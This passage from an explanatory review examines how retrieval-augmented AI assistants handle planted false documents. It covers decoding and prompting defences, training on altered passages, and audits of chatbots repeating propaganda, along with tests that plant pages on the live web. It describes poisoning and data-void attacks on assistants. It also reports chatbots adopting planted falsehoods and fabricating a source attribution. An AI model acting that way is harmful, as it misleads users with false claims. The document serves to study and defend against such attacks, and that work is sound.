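λ moves the answer towards the document when it is positive and towards the model's memory when it is negative. When the two sources predict similar tokens, λ is close to zero and the software leaves the answer alone. When they disagree, the sign of λ depends on the confidence of each prediction and on whether the user asked for the truth or for an answer that follows the document. Its size depends on how reliable the favoured source appears.

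Suppose a document names Sydney as Australia's capital. Given the full prompt, the model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.2. It assigns them 0.8 and 0.1 from the document alone, and 0.1 and 0.6 from memory. With λ = −0.5, the adjusted weights are about 0.25 for "Sydney" and 0.49 for "Canberra", so the correct answer now has the higher weight.

Intent-guided decoding raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy to 89.4% on questions where a misleading passage had cut it from 92.8% to 36.0%. Across the conflict questions, adoption of the false value fell from 57.9% to 22.5% and correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. Abstentions and other errors together rose only from 16.3% to 19.2%, so the rise in correct answers was more than nine-tenths as large as the fall in adoption.

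On true documents, intent-guided decoding lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. An alternative that compared the model's confidence in each source and then chose a whole answer lowered accuracy much more. For Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 87.8% with intent-guided decoding and to 49.2% with the alternative.

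These results depend on what the model already knows, and recovery was weaker for Mistral-7B, which knew fewer of the answers. If no model has learned a fact, the memory-only versions would probably disagree, leaving the method with nothing reliable to steer towards. Developers also need access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

#### Amplifying the document

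Other decoding methods always shift the model's output towards the document. They compare the model's predictions with and without the document, then amplify the difference. Some amplify it by a fixed factor, while AdaCAD amplifies it more when the two predictions differ more.

Pham and Tran tested these methods on GRACE, a benchmark they built from facts in the public database Wikidata. Each question appears under four conditions: with the true fact, without it, with a false fact in its place, and with both facts. Llama 3.1 8B could answer all 267 questions in the table correctly from memory, but it received a false fact for each one.

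| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| Fixed amplification | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |

When the supplied fact was false, amplification turned abstentions into wrong answers and hardly changed the number of correct ones. When the fact was true, AdaCAD answered 92.8% of the same questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for the ordinary prompt. A developer who tested it only on true documents would see a clear improvement, with fewer needless abstentions. The results don't show that abstention and adoption have separate causes, because a lower threshold for answering would also turn abstentions into wrong answers.

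AdaCAD treats a large difference between the model's predictions with and without the document as a sign that the document contains information the model lacks. But the difference was almost the same when the model's own answer was right (0.375 on AdaCAD's scale) as when it was wrong (0.367). It showed that the model and the document conflicted, but not which to believe.

#### Asking for both answers

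A developer without access to token probabilities can prompt the model to compare the retrieved document with its own knowledge. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask the model for the document's answer and then for its own. The model compares the two, identifies the claim that causes any conflict, judges whether that claim contradicts established knowledge, and then gives its final answer.

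On 2,250 altered contexts, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the context when it conflicted with established facts reached 73.5%, so the extra steps accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The method helped most with swapped names, where accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0%. For altered times, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 71.3%, which could be chance, so the method may not help much against a planted opening date.

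Chen and colleagues scored these answers for accuracy, which does not show how often models abstained instead of repeating the false value. They also warn that a correct answer doesn't show which source it came from. When they corrupted the model's written comparison, Gemini's answers changed a lot, but the Claude models' answers did not. The written steps may therefore have little influence on some models' answers.

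### A prior in place of a fixed winner

Pham and Tran argue that no fixed preference for the document or the model can suit every collection. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Let π be the share of documents that are right. A fixed method then has the score:

score(π) = π × score on true documents + (1 − π) × score on false documents

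For Qwen3.5-35B, an ordinary prompt scored 70.5 with true facts and −63.9 with false ones. AstuteRAG scored 40.1 and −8.4. If 90% of the documents are right, the ordinary prompt would average 57 and AstuteRAG 35. If only half are right, the ordinary prompt would average 3 and AstuteRAG 16. The two methods score the same when about 65% are right, so a developer needs to estimate how reliable the documents are to choose the better one.

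Their own system sets that estimate explicitly. Before answering, the model writes notes on what it knows about the question and repeats this six times. Recurring notes are more likely to reflect knowledge than guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a phrase such as "I believe". The model then reads the documents and notes together and reports what each source supports.

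Finally, a selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. For answers from the documents, it adjusts this estimate to the user's value of π:

new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right documents in the selector's training data, which was 0.25. Suppose the selector gives a document's answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user sets π to 0.25, the probability stays at 0.4, and the system abstains because this is below one half. If the user sets π to 0.5, the odds triple to 2 to 1, so the probability becomes 0.67 and the system answers.

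The GRACE results separate missing facts from false ones. The table shows scores with π set to 0.25.

| Supplied facts | Qwen, ordinary prompt | Qwen, with notes and prior | Llama, ordinary prompt | Llama, with notes and prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70.5 | 64.3 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| Missing | 37.3 | 44.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 |
| False | −63.9 | 17.9 | −19.1 | −4.1 |
| True and false together | 46.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 48.9 |

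The system helped most with false facts, and only Qwen scored lower on true ones. The two models improved in different ways. On false-fact questions that Llama could answer from memory, the system raised its correct answers from 12.0% under the ordinary prompt to 32.2% and reduced its abstentions from 68.2% to 51.3%. Its wrong answers barely changed.

Without the system, Qwen answered such questions wrongly 72.4% of the time, correctly 8.2% of the time, and abstained the remaining 19.4%. With the system, it was right 67.0% of the time, so at least 39 of the 59 additional percentage points must have come from questions it had answered wrongly. The same defence therefore mainly reduced wrong answers in Qwen and abstention in the other model. The benchmark doesn't separate planted values from other wrong answers, so the change in adoption is uncertain.

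The advantage was smaller outside GRACE. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered value, the system scored −29.1 with Llama, 11.1 points above the ordinary prompt. A method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of questions scored higher, at −9.5. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, which Qwen usually got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, below the ordinary prompt's 11.4. Pham and Tran had predicted that the system would not help where the model lacks the knowledge.

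The value of π describes the reliability of the collection as a whole, but an attacker plants documents to target particular questions. A collection could be 99% reliable overall even if most of its documents on a targeted question were planted. Setting π high, which would be correct on average, would then make the system more likely to repeat the falsehood.

### Training models to follow their documents

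Some researchers try to make models resist false documents, while others train them to follow whatever document they receive. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 examples for the second approach. It takes passages from two question sets, replaces the answer in each with another name, date or number of the same type, and treats the substitute as correct. In one example, a passage about Lourdes says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous, and the model should answer "Kiyomori".

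Training a model to follow retrieved text over its memory is reasonable for private files and recent news, where a model that relies on its memory is useless. Such training might also reduce omission, since a model that follows the council's notice more closely should be less likely to leave out its date. But it may also increase adoption, because it rewards the model for repeating a false value that it could have recognised. One altered passage says that an actor came from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the faithful answer is still "Amritsar", so a model trained on this passage learns to ignore a clear sign of tampering.

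Results from methods that favour the document without such training support this concern. FaithfulRAG, one of these methods, finds conflicts between the document and the model's own facts, then answers from the document. With Llama on GRACE, it scored higher than the ordinary prompt on true facts (60.9 against 55.7) but much lower on false ones (−66.4 against −19.1). Intent-guided decoding has a similar effect when the user asks for strict adherence to the document. On one set of altered passages, it raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-14B gave the false answer from 63.0% to 81.0%. This counts as success in that mode because the user asked for the document's answer.

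Advocates of this training can reply that the right priority depends on whether the documents are newer than the model. A model trained before the 2026 football final should accept a later document that names Spain as world champions, but it has less reason to accept one that changes the winner of an earlier tournament. This fits the finding that prompts favouring the model's own knowledge help much more with events before its knowledge cutoff than with later ones. A developer could likewise set a higher π in Pham and Tran's prior for documents about recent events.

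The reply is right about when memory is useful, but a recent document can still be false, and an attacker can put any date on a forgery. Both documents in the pool example are newer than the model, so trusting newer documents does not show which one is right.

### Which defence for which failure

The table covers the defences above and two methods that favour the document. These experiments used short answers, so the entries about omission are predictions.

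| Method | Failure it reduces | Failure it may add |
|---|---|---|
| More true documents in the collection | Adoption and induced refusals | Answers that are neither correct nor the planted value |
| Explaining the answer, with memory as a fallback (InstructRAG) | Induced refusals and some adoption | Wrong answers from memory |
| Merging documents with memory (AstuteRAG) | Induced refusals and some adoption | Wrong answers from memory |
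| Answering from each document alone, then aggregating (RobustRAG) | Adoption and some induced refusals | Abstention when the documents are true |
| Removing groups of suspicious documents (TrustRAG) | Adoption and induced refusals | Wrong answers when the documents are true |
| Scoring each claim (ReliableRAG) | Errors caused by planted documents, of unknown type | Abstention, or omission in long answers |
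| Intent-guided decoding, when the user wants the truth | Adoption of falsehoods that contradict what the model knows | Some errors when the documents are true |
| Asking for both answers in the prompt | Errors caused by planted documents, mainly swapped names and contradictions | Unknown, because the test scored only accuracy |
| Notes with an adjustable prior | Wrong answers or abstention, depending on the model | Errors when the model lacks the knowledge or the prior is wrong |
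| Amplifying the document (AdaCAD) | Needless abstention when the documents are true | Wrong answers when they are false |
| Training to follow documents | Reliance on outdated memory, and perhaps omission | Adoption |

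## Audits of deployed assistants

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the documents or at least planted the false ones. An auditor instead types questions into a public product and grades the replies. For the pool question, the assistant would run its own searches on the live web, and the auditor would see only the answer and perhaps some links. Audits therefore show what users receive but give much weaker evidence about why the assistant gave that answer. If it replied "21 March", it might have read the council's notice but repeated the forum post's date, or it might never have found the notice.

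An assistant can also change between tests. In March 2025 Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, but according to the technology news site The Decoder, it then began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers. By then, reporters may have debunked the claims and companies may have updated their models. Answers can also vary with the user's location, subscription and earlier conversations.

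### Where the refusals went

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, began auditing chatbots in July 2024. Its method, described in its *AI False Claims Monitor*, uses ten false claims that are spreading online and three prompts for each. One prompt is a neutral question about the claim, another is worded as if the claim were true, and the third is written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Analysts label each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

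In August 2024 the ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers, declined in 31% and debunked it in 51%, according to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). A year later they repeated it in 35%, never declined and debunked it in 65%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The table adds figures from NewsGuard's first edition and its editions for September to November 2024 and June and July 2025.

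| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's audits differ in whether they count refusals as failures. Its "fail rate" adds refusals to repetitions of false claims. According to its September 2025 press release, this rate fell from 49% to 35% over a year, while the share of answers containing false claims nearly doubled. An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian narratives instead counted refusals as free of misinformation. It put 389 of 570 answers in that category, including 144 refusals, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian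 disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

The monthly figures are a poor fit for NewsGuard's account of the change from 2024 to 2025, a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gained live web search, stopped declining to answer, and began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites. Between August 2024 and July 2025, refusals fell by 26 percentage points, while debunks rose by 24 and repetitions by only 2. Most of the increase in repetitions came the following month, when they rose by 15 points and refusals fell by only 5, so at least 10 points of that rise must have replaced debunks. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because a single false passage in Setiawan's experiment was enough to make small models answer questions that they otherwise declined.

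The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. Because it gave no refusals in 2024, all 14 of its false answers in 2025 replaced debunks. The rounded percentages imply that the other nine chatbots together gave 93 fewer refusals, 37 more repetitions and 56 more debunks. Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims at the same rate in both years, so any net drop in its refusals was matched by an equal rise in debunks.

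These are net changes, so they don't show what happened to any particular refusal. NewsGuard picks new claims each month, so nobody knows how the 2025 chatbots would have answered the questions that the 2024 chatbots declined. Each claim supplies a tenth of the answers, so one unusually persuasive falsehood can raise the monthly repetition rate by up to ten points. The size of the changes also depends on the starting month. Measured from July 2024, repetition rose by only 5 points and debunks by 24. To find out what happened to the refusals, an auditor would have to ask old and new versions of each chatbot the same questions, with search switched on and off.

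A chatbot in these audits can also repeat a false claim without having accepted it from retrieved text. NewsGuard's misinformation label includes answers that repeat the claim with a caveat. The prompts that imitate a propagandist may ask for a false story, and a chatbot that writes one hasn't necessarily been deceived. VOA, the US broadcaster, reported in 2024 that about 70% of the repeated falsehoods came from such prompts. NewsGuard defends these prompts by arguing that real propagandists use chatbots too. That is a good reason to test them, but a rate for ordinary users would be more informative without them.

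There is stronger evidence that assistants have almost stopped refusing questions than there is about the consequences. In a 2025 audit of news questions by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), four assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, according to ComplexDiscovery. An audit of medical answers described by the BMJ (2026) found two refusals in 250 questions. The rate at which chatbots repeat false claims has not risen steadily since August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots.

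### Two pictures from August 2026

The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard carried out the most favourable of the recent audits, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). It used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

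An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by giving the correct answer or challenging the premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a fail, and one that did only some was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

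Some of the muddled answers give both sides but don't help the reader much. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had been found. It would count as a success if answers were scored on whether they mention a doubt, although many readers would have stopped before reaching that paragraph.

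In the same month, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported 39 major errors from the first five months of a trial. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok also misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

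The two reports differ less than they seem to. The chatbots NPR tested gave 180 answers, a quarter of which is about 45. Full Fact listed 39 entries of errors, some covering several models, but didn't say how many questions it had asked, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

The tests also differed in ways that should have made Full Fact's harder:

- Full Fact asked before its own debunking was online. NPR collected its answers in mid-July, by which time some of the narratives were months old.
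- Of Full Fact's 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or video. NPR's questions were about events.
- Full Fact used an API, a connection for software developers, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. NPR's test used the chatbots that the public uses, with web access.

Google and OpenAI both objected to Full Fact's use of the API. OpenAI added that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files, and that linking would make a picture much harder to check. These are fair objections to applying the results to ordinary users. Google also said that its public Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. This reply is weaker because Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks could already have been available to the search.

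Full Fact's second round of questions is more informative about planted values than its total. After Full Fact published its fact checks, every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and some of the other corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. These results are consistent with a true source protecting against a false one. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made a new one by denying that he was the mayor. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that nobody had fact-checked, so some of the improvement could be due to other news coverage or to chance.

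Full Fact's list also combines different failures. Accepting the Ryanair picture was adoption. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that a traffic jam in Armenia was at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, which was wrong but did not repeat the false story's location, Crimea. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake to adoption when it called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. Making models more suspicious of pictures might reduce adoption but lead them to reject more genuine images.

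### Flooding or empty space

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The network had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's view that the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers. Some researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with propaganda in the hope that it will end up in a model's training data or search results.

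Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation, data voids, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). A data void is a topic on which credible sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. They wrote 13 prompts based on Pravda stories: five from NewsGuard's report, three about widely debunked claims and five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked. They put each prompt to each of four chatbots four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

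Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the obscure ones, and none from prompts about claims that reputable media had debunked. The researchers argue that if flooding alone were enough to get Pravda sites cited, links to them should have appeared across all three kinds of prompt.

The researchers have good evidence that assistants cite Pravda, but weaker evidence that they adopt its false claims. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the false claim, so 17 of the 21 false answers had no such link. Citing Pravda and supporting a falsehood also occurred mostly in different products. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini's rate of 13.5% implies that it gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Those claims may have come from other websites, or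 the models may have accepted the question's premise without a source. The researchers did not have the retrieved pages, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucination.

NewsGuard's 33% and this 5% measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, for using prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. Their own study used few prompts and tested chatbots from spring 2025. When others fail to replicate its results, NewsGuard generally responds that the web changes as reporters catch up with a story. If so, its audits test claims while there is still little reliable reporting on them.

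The explanations are also less opposed than the titles suggest, because a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. At a Washington think tank's event, transcribed in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the retired admiral Mark Montgomery said that traditional media had left a gap in what language models cite and that authoritarian governments were eager to fill it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this could happen but doubt that it explains Pravda, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

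When a topic has few reliable sources, a gap known as a data void, an assistant is likely to retrieve a falsehood without the true value alongside it. The models Li and colleagues tested nearly always repeated a lone false entry in their shared memory, but seldom did so when the true value was there too. Something similar may happen on the web. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones sparse. But an assistant may also fail to find a credible page that exists, and an audit that records only the answer cannot distinguish that failure from a data void.

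The volume of propaganda still matters because it makes propaganda pages easier to retrieve. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims to four assistants in several wordings. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Across all topics, low-credibility sources made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the rated citations.

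Perplexity had the best record in that study, but in the same year NewsGuard found that it repeated nearly half of the false claims. Vykopal and colleagues took their claims, some of them old and well documented, from published fact checks, whereas NewsGuard used claims that were spreading that month. The different results fit the data-void explanation, although the versions of Perplexity and the prompts also differed.

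The explanations call for different remedies. If flooding is the main cause, a company can block the network's sites or rank them lower. If the cause is a void, blocking one site still leaves the question without a credible answer. Publishing a credible answer, or having the assistant say that it found nothing reliable, would help more. Full Fact's repeated questions suggest a test. Researchers could choose obscure claims that no credible page covers, publish an accurate page about a random half of them, and see whether the assistants' answers improve more for that half.

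### Planting a page on the live web

Some testers have brought audits closer to experiments by planting the falsehood themselves. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a made-up contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. A page can't enter a model's training that quickly, so the assistants must have found it by searching. Nobody had any reason to publish a true ranking, so the falsehood was uncontested. The test shows how little an attacker needs to do when nobody else has written about a subject, but it doesn't show what happens when other sources exist.

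In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) tested how AI products handle false accounts that conflict with an official source. He works for Ahrefs, a marketing-software company that sells a tool for tracking what AI products say about brands. He invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, gave it a website, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. He then added an official FAQ page that denied various rumours, and planted three false accounts on other sites. A blog placed the workshop in Nova City, California, which doesn't exist, and a Reddit post placed it in Seattle. An "investigation" on the publishing site Medium debunked some of these claims but added new false ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

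The products responded differently to the same pages. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted details in 37% to 39% of their answers. Two versions of ChatGPT did so in fewer than 7% and cited the official page in 84%. Claude never used any of the pages and said throughout that the brand did not exist. It therefore repeated none of the falsehoods, but it would also have left out any true statement on the company's site.

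Gemini's answer about the workshop in Nova City correctly called the location fictional, but replaced it with Portland, another planted value. The Medium article had supplied both the correction and the replacement. A check that rewards a source for exposing one falsehood can therefore make that source's next falsehood more credible.

Makosiewicz concluded that AI assistants repeat the most detailed story even when it is false. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* objects that the test did not offer a choice between truth and falsehood. A real company has years of reviews, links and press coverage, while Xarumei had only a new website that looked no more official than the others. Of the 56 questions, 49 assumed something untrue or unproven, such as that the paperweights had a defect rate. The official page consisted mostly of denials and refusals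 to disclose information, so only the false accounts contained names and numbers that could be used in an answer.

The last point is the most damaging, but it applies to some questions more than others. The official page said that the company does not publish unit counts, while a planted account said that it made 634 paperweights in 2023. No source gave another figure, so an assistant could avoid repeating 634 only by reporting that the company does not disclose the number. That resembles the choice between abstaining and adopting an uncontested falsehood. But the official page explicitly denied that anyone had acquired or sued the company, so on those questions the assistants had contradictory sources. Makosiewicz did not report the two kinds of question separately.

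The objection about authority is somewhat overstated. A website in the company's own name is a reason to believe what it says about the company, though a weak one, since anybody can register a name. The ChatGPT models evidently gave it weight. A better test would state on the official page that the company made 210 paperweights in 2023 and plant the figure 634 elsewhere. Makosiewicz also added the official page and the false accounts at the same time, so his results can't show how much protection the page gave.

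### What the audits leave out

None of these audits drew its questions from a representative sample of what people ask. Google told NPR that the test queries were "rare", and Alyukov and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot is likely to repeat Pravda's claims only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered subject. A rate of 5% or 35% therefore applies only to the prompts tested, and nobody outside the companies can say what share of everyday answers contains a planted falsehood.

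An audit can also show that errors have fallen without showing what replaced them. After sharing the queries on which Bing had failed with Microsoft, NPR found that they no longer produce an AI summary. Repeating the test would find fewer repeated falsehoods, but only because Bing had stopped answering. None of NPR's three labels is specifically for abstention, and a response that openly declined to answer would fail at least two of the three tests for a debunk.

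Omission rarely shows up in these audits because the auditors put the false claim in the question, so an answer that says nothing about the claim is plainly evasive. Omission is more likely when the question is general. Someone who asks about the damage to the monastery, for example, might get several accurate paragraphs about its history and repair that never say who shelled it. Neither NewsGuard nor NPR has a label for that kind of answer, and Full Fact was looking for false statements, which the answer doesn't contain.

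The closest measure comes from the audit by the BBC and the EBU, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 31% of the answers had significant problems with sourcing, 20% with accuracy and 14% with missing context. The last figure suggests that omissions are common enough to count separately. But missing context covers more than the omission of a disputed fact, and the journalists did not plant any falsehoods.

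An audit of omission would need open-ended questions, lists of required facts like those used to grade long answers, and a record of the pages the assistant retrieved. The links under an answer are an imperfect substitute for that record. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.
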